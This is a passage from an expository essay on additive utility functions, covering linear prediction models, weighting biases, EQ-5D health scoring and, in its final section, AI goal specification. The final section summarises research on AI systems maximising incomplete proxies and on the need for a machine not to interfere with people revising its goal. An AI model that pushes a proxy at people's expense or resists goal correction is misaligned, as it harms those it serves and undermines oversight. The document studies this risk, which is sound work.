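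Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, discusses an apparent exception. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and 77% of the officers did better than their formulas. But many of the ratios had a few extreme values, and when Goldberg rescaled the ratios before fitting the formulas, 72% of the formulas did better than the officers. The new formulas were still sums, so Libby's had failed because their components were straight lines on the original scale.

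### Random and equal weights

In 1974, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested the idea that the formulas capture what experts know and leave out their lapses. They replaced the experts' weights with random ones, choosing only the direction in which each attribute should count and letting a computer draw the size of each weight, 10,000 times for each task. They also tried giving every attribute the same weight. Before adding the attributes, they put them all on scales with the same average and spread, since weights depend on the scales.

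Dawes reports the correlations with the truth for five tasks:

| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to the truth, new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (861 patients, 29 clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (90 students, 80 judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
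| The same grades (41 judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by teachers (111 students, admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of 180 ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Random weights did at least as well as the judges on every task. They also did about as well as the formulas fitted to the judges, or better, on every task except the ellipses. So the formulas' success owed little to the experts' weights. (The committee's 0.19 rests on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale.)

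Equal weights even did better on students than weights fitted to part of the data and tested on the rest. They did much worse on the psychiatric patients, accounting for about 12% of the variation, compared with 21% for the fitted weights. But Goldberg also reports a formula that gives equal weight to five of the 11 scores, adding three and subtracting two. Its correlation with the diagnoses was 0.44, nearly as high as that of the best possible weights. For these patients, choosing which scores to use and whether to add or subtract them mattered far more than finding exact weights.

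People are good at noticing which features matter, even when they combine them badly. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors scored several features of each sample and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the doctors' own scores did.

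Expert judgement shows the same weakness in hiring. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) compared experts' judgements of applicants with weighted sums that used random weights, in three datasets totalling 847 cases. The sums predicted better than the experts, as long as every applicant got the same weights.

### Why the weights matter so little

The ellipses show how wrong a sum can be about the structure of a problem while still predicting well. The experimenters, Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson, scored each ellipse on size, shape and greyness and set its value at

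ij + jk + ik

where i, j and k are the three scores. This formula consists entirely of interactions. If two of the scores are 1, raising the third by one adds 2 to the value, and if they are both 5, it adds 10. An equally weighted sum of the scores nevertheless correlated 0.97 with the value. More of any attribute always made an ellipse more valuable, so the sum was right about the direction of every change and wrong only about its size.

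A simple sum also works better when the attributes tend to rise together. In the next table, students who do well on a test usually have good grades too, but larger flats tend to be worse on price. Each total gives double weight to one of the two attributes.

| Option | First score | Second score | Total, first counts double | Total, second counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A (test, grades) | 8 | 9 | 25 | 26 |
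| Student B | 6 | 5 | 17 | 16 |
| Student C | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| Large flat (size, cheapness) | 9 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Medium flat | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Small flat | 2 | 9 | 13 | 20 |

The students keep their order whichever attribute counts double, while the order of the flats reverses. In general, if two attributes have the same spread and a correlation of r, the two ways of weighting them have a correlation of

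(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

The correlation between the two totals is 0.93 when the correlation between the attributes, r, is 0.5, and still 0.80 when the attributes are unrelated. It falls to zero when r is −0.8, and below that the two totals tend to rank options in opposite orders. When attributes rise together, the choice of weights matters less as more attributes are added. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) recounts Samuel Wilks's 1938 proof that, with enough such attributes, almost any positive weights give the same prediction.

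Small errors in the weights reduce accuracy only slightly, because the loss grows with the square of the error. Wainer considers an attribute whose correct weight is 0.9 on a standardised scale, so that it accounts for 81% of the variation in the outcome. With a weight of 0.8, it still accounts for 80%.

When noise from luck and unmeasured causes affects the outcome, a small sample isn't enough to find the correct weights, and fitting them may introduce larger errors than making them equal. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per attribute to predict new cases better than equal weights. The grade data had 90 students and 10 attributes, or nine students per attribute. The psychiatric data had 78 patients per score, which helps explain why fitted weights did so well there.

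### How complete are theories of choice?

Choices between gambles usually have no correct answer to check them against, as a diagnosis does, so economists ask how much of people's behaviour a theory predicts. A theory's raw prediction error doesn't show this, because some of the behaviour may be impossible to predict from the available information.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2022, therefore compare a theory with a naive rule and with the best possible rule:

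completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

If a naive rule has an error of 100, a theory 40 and the best possible rule 20, the theory removes 60 of the 80 points of avoidable error, so it is 75% complete. To estimate the lowest possible error, the economists make a table of the average answer that some people gave to each gamble, then use it to predict everyone else's answers. This method needs many answers to each gamble but no theory.

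Cumulative prospect theory, a version of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, holds that people value gains and losses from a reference point and do not weight chances in proportion to their size. On this measure, the theory was 95% complete at predicting how much money people consider as good as a given gamble. Its mean squared error was still 67, so its predictions typically missed by about 8 units of money. Most of that error was unavoidable for any rule that uses only the prizes and their chances, because different people give different answers about the same gamble. The best theory of how people imitate random sequences, such as coin tosses, was only 24% complete.

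So a theory can be nearly complete and still predict individuals badly. The gambles paid only money, so the 95% figure is no evidence that people add up health, family and freedom.

A theory can also achieve high completeness just by being flexible enough. The table of averages is 100% complete by definition, and so is the utility function of ones and zeros that fits any behaviour. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, a measure of how much conceivable behaviour a theory rules out, and a useful theory scores high on both.

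In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) draws each theory's parameters, such as how strongly people distort chances, from values that earlier studies found plausible, rather than fitting them to the data. Prospect theory then keeps 66% of the completeness it has when fitted, and expected utility theory keeps 85%. Disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to disappointing results, keeps only 3%, so nearly all its apparent success came from fitting. Prospect theory still does at least as well as the other two on both completeness and restrictiveness. The formulas alone exclude little behaviour, but adding the parameter values from earlier studies excludes most of the rest.

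A sum is also flexible when the curve for each attribute can be chosen freely. Researchers could test it in a similar way by estimating a person's components from one set of choices and using them, unchanged, to predict choices of another kind.

### Models that learn from the data

With enough data, researchers can have a computer search for the formula. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published an experiment on risky choice with thousands of pairs of gambles, far more than any earlier one. They trained neural networks restricted to the form of a particular theory, such as expected utility, and then relaxed the restrictions step by step. The most accurate networks treated prizes and chances differently depending on both gambles in the pair, which no fixed utility function for single gambles allows.

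Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025, covers many more kinds of task. They further trained a large language model on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models in almost every experiment.

Critics doubted that the model explained the choices it predicted. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it can repeat far longer strings of digits than people can remember. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu found that it still predicted many answers accurately when they removed the task instructions. A person could not do the task without the instructions, so the model was probably relying on regularities in the sequence of earlier answers. Hoffman's distinction between predicting judgements and explaining them therefore applies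 to a model with billions of parameters as well as to one with 11 weights.

### From predictions to values

Dawes predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Among 27 people in Oregon, the result correlated 0.40 with how happy they said they were in their relationship, although neither number predicted happiness reliably by itself. This doesn't show that one more argument reduces a couple's happiness by as much as making love once more adds to it. The two rates might also be symptoms of happiness rather than causes of it, and the formula would predict just as well if they were.

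The same goes for a formula that predicts someone's choices. Suppose a person has chosen among jobs in which pay and interest had a correlation of 0.9. Scores from a formula that gives pay double weight would have a correlation of 0.99 with scores from one that gives interest double weight, so it would be hard to tell from the person's past choices which formula fits better. If the person later chooses between a dull job with high pay and an interesting one with low pay, the formulas may predict different choices. A good record of prediction therefore supports using a sum for more choices of the same kind, but it is weak evidence for the weights and, as the ellipses show, weak evidence against interactions.

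Departures from the formula are also harder to interpret when the judgement is about values. Goldberg could check the diagnoses and found that the clinicians' departures did slightly more harm than good. When someone turns down the job with the higher total, there is no such check to show whether they were tired that day or cared about something the formula leaves out. One can ask the person to judge the same jobs again on several other days, as Franklin spread his lists over three or four days. Random lapses should mostly cancel out, so if the person keeps turning the job down, the formula is probably missing something.

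## What goes wrong when real decisions rest on a sum?

Weights matter less when attributes rise together, as students' test scores and grades usually do. Attributes rarely rise together among shortlisted options, because people choosing a flat, for example, have already ruled out any that is smaller, more expensive and in a worse location than another. Mistakes in the weights therefore do more harm in decisions than in predictions, and people make some of these mistakes regularly.

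### Splitting an attribute raises its weight

In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the attributes in value trees, which divide broad objectives into more specific attributes. Each tree divided three objectives into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree. This happened with several ways of asking for weights, though less when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgements of whole options.

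A house buyer may legitimately replace the row for total cost with three rows for the mortgage, maintenance and insurance. The three new weights should add up to the old one, but in practice they tend to add up to more. This mistake differs from counting the same thing twice, as a buyer does by treating a central location and a short commute as separate advantages. Abbas warns against another case of double counting, in which maintenance gets a row beside total cost.

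*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* bases a correction method on the conjecture that people start by giving equal weight to each attribute they are shown, then adjust too little. Suppose cost deserves a weight of 0.2 and a person adjusts only halfway from equal weights to that figure. If cost is one of three attributes, its weight starts at 0.33 and ends at 0.27. If cost is split into three attributes, making five in total, its combined weight starts at 0.6 and ends at 0.4.

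*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports a later experiment in which splitting an attribute could also lower its weight. One proposed reason is that people's answers mainly reflect the order of the attributes, not how much more one matters than another. Suppose someone gives three attributes 3, 2 and 1 points in order of importance, so the first gets half the weight. They then split the first attribute in two and give the resulting four attributes 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Together, the two halves get 7 of the 10 points if they rank first and second, but only 3 if they rank third and fourth.

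Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, also warn against reading group averages as if they described each person. An average rise of 0.1 could mean that everyone's weight rose by 0.1, or that half the group's weights rose by 0.3 and the other half's fell by 0.1. So an analyst can't safely correct one person's weights by subtracting the average bias. It is safer to ask that person for the weight of cost as a whole, then for the weights of its parts, and discuss any difference.

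### Ignoring the range

A weight also depends on how much the options differ. Suppose the flat hunter values £100 off the monthly rent as much as 10 extra square metres, and each component rises in a straight line from 0 for the worst flat on the list to 1 for the best. The flats range from 40 to 80 square metres. If the rents range from £500 to £600, the whole range of rents is worth 10 square metres and the range of sizes is worth 40, so the weights should be 0.2 for rent and 0.8 for size. If a flat at £1,300 is added, the range of rents becomes worth 80 square metres, and the weights should be about 0.67 for rent and 0.33 for size, even though the flat hunter's values haven't changed.

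Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the attributes' ranges and found that people adjusted their weights less than they should. The error was larger when people stated directly how many times more important one attribute was than another than when the researchers inferred the weights by regression. Weights based on an intuitive range were no better than the others, which counts against defending plain ratings of importance on the ground that people have some natural range in mind when they give them.

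The errors can be large. If rent and size get equal weights for both lists, the flat hunter treats £100 as worth 40 square metres with the first list and 5 with the second, when the right figure is 10 for both.

Swing weighting tries to prevent this by putting the range into the question:

1. The flat hunter imagines a flat with the worst level of every attribute, so that it costs £1,300, has 40 square metres and is in the suburbs.
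2. They choose the one attribute they would most like to move from its worst level to its best. Here it is the rent, and this change, or swing, gets 100 points.
3. They compare the other swings with it. Going from 40 to 80 square metres gets 50 points, and moving to the centre gets 25.
4. They divide each number by the total of 175, which gives weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

"Rent matters twice as much as size" now has a definite meaning, but it is still a hard judgement, and people may not use the range properly even when it is named. Von Nitzsch and Weber's participants also gave weights for particular ranges, and they still adjusted them too little. Swing weighting may not prevent splitting from distorting the weights either, since a person who sees three rows for cost can still give them too many points in total.

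The flat hunter can at least check their answers against a trade-off. If a difference of £800 in monthly rent gets 100 points and a difference of 40 square metres gets 50, they should be willing to pay £400 more a month for the extra space. If that seems absurd to them, they should change the points.

### Why a linear sum never picks some compromises

Even perfect weights cannot make up for components of the wrong shape. Suppose three options have scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two attributes. If the first attribute has weight w and the second has 1 − w, a linear sum gives the options 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two totals is always 5 or more, so no weights make the third option win. Now suppose each component is the square root of the score:

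| Option | Linear sum, equal weights | Sum of square roots, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 5 | 1.58 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 1.58 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 2 |

The third option now wins, and it keeps winning as long as neither weight exceeds about 0.63. Both functions are additive, but only the one with square roots has diminishing returns.

This is consistent with the earlier result that every efficient plan maximises some weighted sum, because that result assumes a person can choose at random. A coin toss between the first two options averages 5 on each attribute, which beats 4 on both. But whoever tosses the coin ends up with nothing on one attribute, so they may sensibly prefer the certain compromise.

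An analyst who uses straight lines and tries many weights to be fair to everyone will see the compromise lose every time, and can easily but wrongly conclude that it is a poor option on any view of what matters.

### Should a donor give everything to one charity?

A well-known argument holds that a consistent donor gives everything to one charity. Suppose a donor has £1,000, and a pound does M₁ of good at the first charity and M₂ at the second. If the first gets x pounds, the total good is

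M₁x + M₂(1,000 − x)

If M₁ is larger, every pound moved to the first charity raises the total, so the donor should move them all.

This assumes that the donor cares only about what the charities achieve, judges uncertain results by their expected value, and gives too little to change how much good a further pound does at either charity. The donor's values need not be linear, or even additive, because almost any smooth function is close to a linear sum for small changes. If the value of a charity's work grows with the logarithm of its budget, a gift of £1,000 to a charity with £10 million lowers the value of the next pound by about 0.01%. The donor then has a reason to split the gift only if the two charities are almost exactly equally good at the margin. A gift of £5 million would lower the value of the next pound by a third, and a donor that rich may well have reason to split.

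Being unsure which charity is better doesn't change the conclusion much. The expected good per pound is still roughly constant for a small gift, so if the first charity looks better on balance, it looks better for every pound.

People do not pick one charity and give it all they can. This is evidence only against the particular sum in the argument, but critics of utility functions have concluded more broadly that people "don't sum". Suppose a donor wants the satisfaction of having helped each cause, and this satisfaction grows with the square root of the gift. Giving £1,000 to one charity brings 31.6 units of satisfaction, while giving £500 to each of two brings 44.7 in total. The diminishing returns matter because the gift is large compared with what the donor has given before, even though it is tiny compared with the charities' budgets. Or the donor may want to be seen as generous. Giving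 to both Oxfam and the WWF will impress people who care about famine as well as people who care about pandas.

A defender who can always propose another motive may end up with an account that fits any behavior, like a utility function that assigns one to whatever a person does and zero to everything else. But the reputation explanation can be tested, because it predicts that people spread their gifts across fewer charities when they give anonymously. A donor who cares only about results can't use reputation to justify spreading a small gift.

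The critics also object that someone who acted on a sum of values would never play chess while anyone was hungry. That follows if each hour of leisure adds the same small amount to the sum. If an hour adds a lot for someone who has hardly any free time, the highest sum will include some chess. The amount depends on how heavily the person weighs strangers' needs against their own, and someone who weighed them equally might have to give up most of their chess.

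### How a questionnaire becomes a health score

Health services use sums to help decide which treatments to pay for. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on these decisions. Its preferred measure of adults' quality of life is the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three levels of severity for each, from no problems to extreme problems, and the newer one has five. As NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains, a value set then converts the answers into a number on a scale where 0 is being dead and 1 is perfect health.

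*Health-Related Quality of Life in People Living with HIV and Hypertension*, a report on a trial of text messages to patients, gives the general formula for the newer version:

score = 1 − d₁ − d₂ − d₃ − d₄ − d₅

Each d is the decrement, or loss, for the patient's level of problems on one dimension, and it is zero if they have none. Each of the five dimensions has four levels of problems, so 20 decrements are enough to score all 3,125 possible combinations of answers.

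The decrements come from interviews with members of the public. In a time trade-off, an interviewer describes a state of health and asks how much life a person would give up to avoid it. Someone who finds ten years in that state exactly as good as seven in full health gives it a value of 0.7. People value only a sample of states, and a statistical model estimates the decrements from those values. Some states get values below zero, because people consider them worse than being dead.

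### From one patient's pain to a cost per year

The UK value set for the older version, based on interviews from 1993, is not a plain sum. It subtracts 0.081 if a patient has any problem, and a further 0.269 if any problem is extreme. Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026) note in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* that this second amount, called the N3 term, applies to 211 of the 243 possible states. It is an interaction because the value set subtracts it only once, however many extreme problems a patient has.

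Take a patient with extreme pain and some problems with walking and usual activities. The value set subtracts 0.386 for the pain, 0.069 for walking and 0.036 for usual activities. With the two extra amounts, the patient scores 0.159. A treatment that reduces the pain to moderate, for which the decrement is 0.123, also removes the N3 term. Now take a second patient who is the same except for extreme anxiety, with a decrement of 0.236, which the treatment doesn't affect:

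| | Score with extreme pain | Score with moderate pain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.159 | 0.691 | 0.532 |
| Second patient, also extremely anxious | −0.077 | 0.186 | 0.263 |

The same relief from pain is worth about twice as much to the first patient.

Health economists combine quality with length of life by multiplying each state's score by the years a patient spends in it and adding up the results. The unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), equal to one year in perfect health. Over ten years, the first patient gains 5.32 QALYs and the second gains 2.63. If the treatment costs £100,000 more than the alternative, each extra QALY costs about £19,000 for patients like the first and £38,000 for patients like the second. These figures leave out the discount that analysts apply to future years. NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so the treatment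 would look like good value for the first group and poor value for the second.

QALYs are also a sum over time. A year in pain counts the same whether it comes before or after a good year, so anyone who agrees with Velleman that improvement is valuable in itself will think QALYs leave something out.

### Multiplying health problems together

The Health Utilities Index, which researchers at McMaster University in Canada developed, uses Keeney's multiplicative form. Its third version covers eight attributes, including vision, hearing, emotion and pain. Each level of an attribute has a factor between 0 and 1, and the score is

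1.371 × (the product of the eight factors) − 0.371

The most severe pain has a factor of 0.55 and the worst emotional state has a factor of 0.46. Someone with only the pain scores 0.38, someone with only the emotional problem scores 0.26, and someone with both scores −0.02. Curing the pain therefore adds about 0.62 to the score of someone with no other problem, but only 0.28 to the score of someone who also has the emotional problem. In Keeney's terms, the attributes are complements. The old EQ-5D value set gives a similar result for extreme problems, but the Index does so for every problem, including mild ones.

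Comparing the two questionnaires cannot settle which form is better, because they also describe health differently. A fair test would fit both forms to the same people's answers. *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway* instead compares two kinds of sum over dimensions. Its "multiplicative" models multiply a weight for each dimension by a factor for how severe the problem is, then subtract the five results from 1. These models use eight numbers instead of 20, and they predicted people's valuations slightly better than the additive ones did. The result supports a simpler sum, but it is no evidence for the form that the Health Utilities Index uses.

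Feng, Devlin and colleagues (2017) fitted models with and without interactions to valuations by 996 people in England in *New methods for modelling EQ-5D-5L value sets*. The value set that Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) published from those data in *Valuing health-related quality of life* has no interaction term.

*An Exploratory Study to Test the Impact on Three “Bolt-On” Items* provides some evidence against a plain sum. It added a sixth dimension, either vision, hearing or tiredness, to descriptions of health states. Adding a severe problem of any of the three kinds significantly lowered the value of a mild health state. Adding one to a severe state also lowered its value, but not significantly. This is roughly what one would expect if each further problem mattered less, although a difference between a significant and an insignificant result is weak evidence by itself. The study also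 found that people gave a moderately poor health state a higher value when they were told it included no problems with hearing than when hearing was not mentioned. Neither a plain sum nor a form in which each further problem matters less explains this, because under both, the absence of a problem should change nothing.

### The 2026 value set

Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, interviewed 1,200 adults across the UK to value 102 health states on the newer questionnaire. NICE has used the value set in its standard analyses since 27 August 2026. *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland* describes the value set's scoring as additive. So the same reduction in pain adds the same amount to a patient's score whether or not they are also extremely anxious.

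The weights have changed too. Anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, and mobility and self-care for less, according to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* by OHE, a health economics research organisation. Pain still counts the most. OHE cautions that part of the change may come from the new questionnaire and interview method rather than from people's values.

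The worst possible state scores −0.567, close to the old −0.594, but most states in between score higher than before. To see why this matters, suppose a state's value rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A drug that gives patients another year in that state used to add 0.4 QALYs and now adds 0.6. A drug that restores them to perfect health for a year used to add 0.6 and now adds 0.4. Biz and colleagues estimated the effect on 39 past NICE decisions:

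| Type of treatment | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | Rose in 7, fell in 4 | Fell in 7, rose in 4 |
| Other conditions, improves quality of life only | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

A 61% rise would take a treatment's cost from £22,000 per QALY to about £35,500, just above the top of NICE's range. The treatments in the last row were for conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports that the ABPI, the drug industry's trade association, analysed 71 appraisals and found that patients could lose access to some medicines. The ABPI's members sell those medicines, but its analysis agrees with Biz and colleagues' on which kinds of treatment become less cost-effective.

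The public may not want this result. OHE points out that the interviewers asked people about their own health. When researchers instead ask how a health service should set priorities for people near the end of life, many say it should put improving quality of life ahead of extending it. The two answers are compatible, but a sum built from people's preferences about their own health may be a poor guide to what they want a health service to prioritise.

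### Treating the weights as provisional

No independent standard shows which value set is correct, so it is sensible to try more than one. In *EQ-5D population norms for England*, Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) scored the same 7,169 people with the new UK value set and with the one by Devlin and colleagues, which NICE never recommended. The averages were almost identical, at 0.891 and 0.885, but among people who called their health very bad they were 0.243 and 0.313, mostly because the two sets score severe pain differently. The choice of value set therefore hardly matters for a survey of the whole population, but it could decide whether a treatment for severe pain looks worth its cost.

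Sometimes analysts have no suitable weights. The researchers in the text-message trial scored patients with a Ugandan value set because South Africa had none at the time. *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses* shows how much this choice can matter by applying value sets from a range of countries to two international trials. The estimated gain in health differed by 0.013 between the highest and lowest value sets in one trial and by 0.008 in the other. Different ways of filling in missing data changed it by 0.004 and 0.003. Analysts routinely test their assumptions about missing data, but these figures suggest they have more reason to test the value set.

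For a personal decision, finding the weight at which the choice would change is often enough. On the original three attributes, flat A scored +2 for location and −4 for the other two together, and flat B scored −2 and +2. If the flat hunter multiplies the location scores by w, the totals are 2w − 4 for flat A and 2 − 2w for flat B, which are equal when w is 1.5. A flat hunter who is sure that w is between 0.8 and 1.3 can therefore take flat B without choosing an exact value. If w could be as high as 2, the flat hunter needs to think more about the weight for location, but not about the other weights.

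Trying different weights can't make up for an attribute missing from the list, which can do more damage when a machine maximizes the total. Nor will it ever make (4, 4) score highest in a linear sum. The flat hunter should therefore also try components with diminishing returns, and check whether any pair of attributes is worth more or less together than separately. If one of these changes reverses the choice, more precise weights won't settle which flat to pick.

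## What happens when a machine maximises an approximate sum?

Much of the debate about human utility functions came from the question of what goal to give an AI. A flat hunter who has forgotten an attribute may sense that something is wrong with the flat with the highest total and add a row to the table, but a machine that simply maximises the total will take that flat.

### Leaving out one value

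In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, criticised people who thought they had found a very simple utility function that would make a superintelligence safe. One proposal was to maximise complexity. When he asked what would happen to a mother's love for her children, its supporters answered that the parent-child relationship is complex, so the machine would encourage it. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would also check whether anything else was more complex.

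In the post, Yudkowsky rejects short utility functions, but not utility functions in general, which can have any number of terms. He held that people have many separate values, and that parents do not derive their love for a child from any other value. Leaving just one of these values out of a machine's utility function could ruin the result. His example was a machine that pursues everything people want for themselves except control over their own lives.

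Yudkowsky mostly asserts this, and the evidence on prediction seems to count against it. Leaving a component out of a sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and even random weights predicted well in the studies Dawes described. But the attributes in those studies often rose together, so one could stand in for another, and the formulas could not change them. A machine that acts on the world can raise one attribute by lowering another.

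### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model of this. It has four parts:

- A person's utility depends on several attributes, and more of any attribute is always better.
- The attributes share limited resources, so lowering one frees resources for the others.
- The person gives a machine a proxy, a utility function that covers only some of the attributes.
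- The machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go, or keeps raising it for ever.

Their first theorem is that if the machine settles in some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

Maximising an approximate sum need not be a disaster. Suppose a household assistant divides £100,000 between spending on comfort, c, and savings, m, both in thousands of pounds, so that c + m = 100. The household's utility is 20√c + m, and m can fall below zero if the assistant borrows.

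| Comfort | Savings | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 175 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 225 | −125 | 175 |
| 400 | −300 | 100 |
| 10,000 | −9,900 | −7,900 |

The assistant starts in the first row with a proxy that covers only comfort. At first the assistant helps, because the household has too little comfort. Beyond 100, each further £1,000 of comfort is worth less than the savings it uses up, but the proxy keeps rising. If the bank stops lending at £50,000, the household ends with a utility of about 195, still higher than at the start. If the bank lends more than £125,000, the household ends worse off than it began, and without a credit limit its utility can keep falling indefinitely.

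The second theorem gives the general condition. For every level of utility, the feasible outcomes at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, so that going far enough in any direction leads to an outcome that is infeasible or below that level. If this condition holds, maximising any proxy that leaves out an attribute and always rises with the ones it includes will eventually push utility below any chosen level, as long as a missing attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, some incomplete proxies avoid this.

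The condition holds if utility and resource use are both sums over attributes, and each attribute's marginal utility per unit of resources falls towards zero. In the example, only comfort's marginal utility falls this way, which is enough there. So the failure does not depend on interactions between attributes, since the household's true utility is a plain sum.

This can happen even when the sum leaves nothing out. At the start, another £1,000 is worth about 2 if the household spends it on comfort and 1 if it saves it, so the linear sum 2c + m is nearly exact for small changes. But since m = 100 − c, this sum equals 100 + c, and a machine that maximised it would also borrow without limit.

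A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) objected that the results depend heavily on the assumption that more is always better, and that the second theorem comes close to restating its own condition. The objection is fair, but because the results follow so directly from the assumptions, the assumptions are easy to test. If cutting savings freed nothing for comfort, the assistant would have no reason to cut them. If comfort depended on savings, the assistant would protect savings as a means to comfort. If the proxy stopped rising once comfort reached 100, the theorem would not apply, and the household would end in the best row of the table.

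### Freezing the rest, or correcting the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first requires the machine to keep every missing attribute at its present level. If the proxy matches true utility at those levels, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, this leaves the assistant with nothing to do, because it can pay for comfort only out of savings. If its list had more attributes, it could still trade some off against others.

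Keeping things as they are can also be harmful. A reviewer gave the example of a garden with a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy. To keep the height constant, the machine would have to keep cutting the tree.

The second remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this does not help, because a machine could do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the first revision, and the only safe choice is never to switch it on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine wastes nothing, so it lowers a missing attribute only as far as it needs to. If the person always lists the attributes with the highest marginal utility per unit of resources, then small enough steps raise true utility. In the example, the person lists comfort while spending on it is below 100, then stops the assistant. The remedy also requires that the machine not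 change the world faster than the person can react, or interfere with the person's ability to change its goal.

Combining the remedies works even better. In each round, the person lists only the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal utility per unit of resources, and the machine keeps the rest unchanged. If returns diminish and resource use does not fall as attributes rise, this process leads to the best possible outcome.

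A reviewer objected that the person needs to know the true utility function to choose the right attributes, and could then give that function to the machine. This seems too strong, since the person needs to know only what matters most at the moment. Surveys like the one by Benjamin and colleagues measure something close to this, but they can't rank an attribute that nobody thought to include.

### Learning values from what people do

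If people cannot write down everything they value, a machine might infer it from their behaviour through inverse reinforcement learning. This method usually assumes that people choose what they value most, apart from random errors, but many human errors are systematic. The machine therefore has to infer both what a person values and how the person acts on those values, including any mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. Any values fit any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person chooses. Take someone who eats cake every evening:

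| What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Cake more than health | Without error |
| Health more than cake | Gives in to temptation |
| Nothing | By fixed habits |
| Avoiding cake above all | Always takes the option they value least |

All four explanations make the same predictions about the person's evenings. More observation does not help the machine choose between them, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

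Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the way of choosing. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person values nothing, and another is that their utility function gives one to whatever they do and zero to everything else. A realistic explanation has to specify how strong each human bias is, which probably makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it, and the lengths depend on the programming language.

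Their result about reversed values is firmer. If an explanation fits a person's behaviour, one can reverse the sign of every value and assume that the person pursues the opposite of what they value. This second explanation fits equally well and is hardly any longer. Assuming that values are a sum doesn't rule it out either, because reversing a sum gives another sum with the same number of components.

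Machines may still be able to learn what people want. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the evidence of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs such assumptions too. Asking people what they want helps only if the machine has further assumptions about whether their answers are honest and well informed, because answering is also a kind of behaviour.

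### Things people value for the sake of others

Even correct numbers can leave out why a person values something. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who wants a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid flu. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and the vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccine is then worth 15 to her, but nothing if she turns out to be immune.

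A machine that had watched Miriam get vaccinated might give vaccination its own component. It would then keep vaccinating her after she became immune. If it also had a component for avoiding flu, it would count the same benefit twice, as the flat hunter did with a central location and a short commute.

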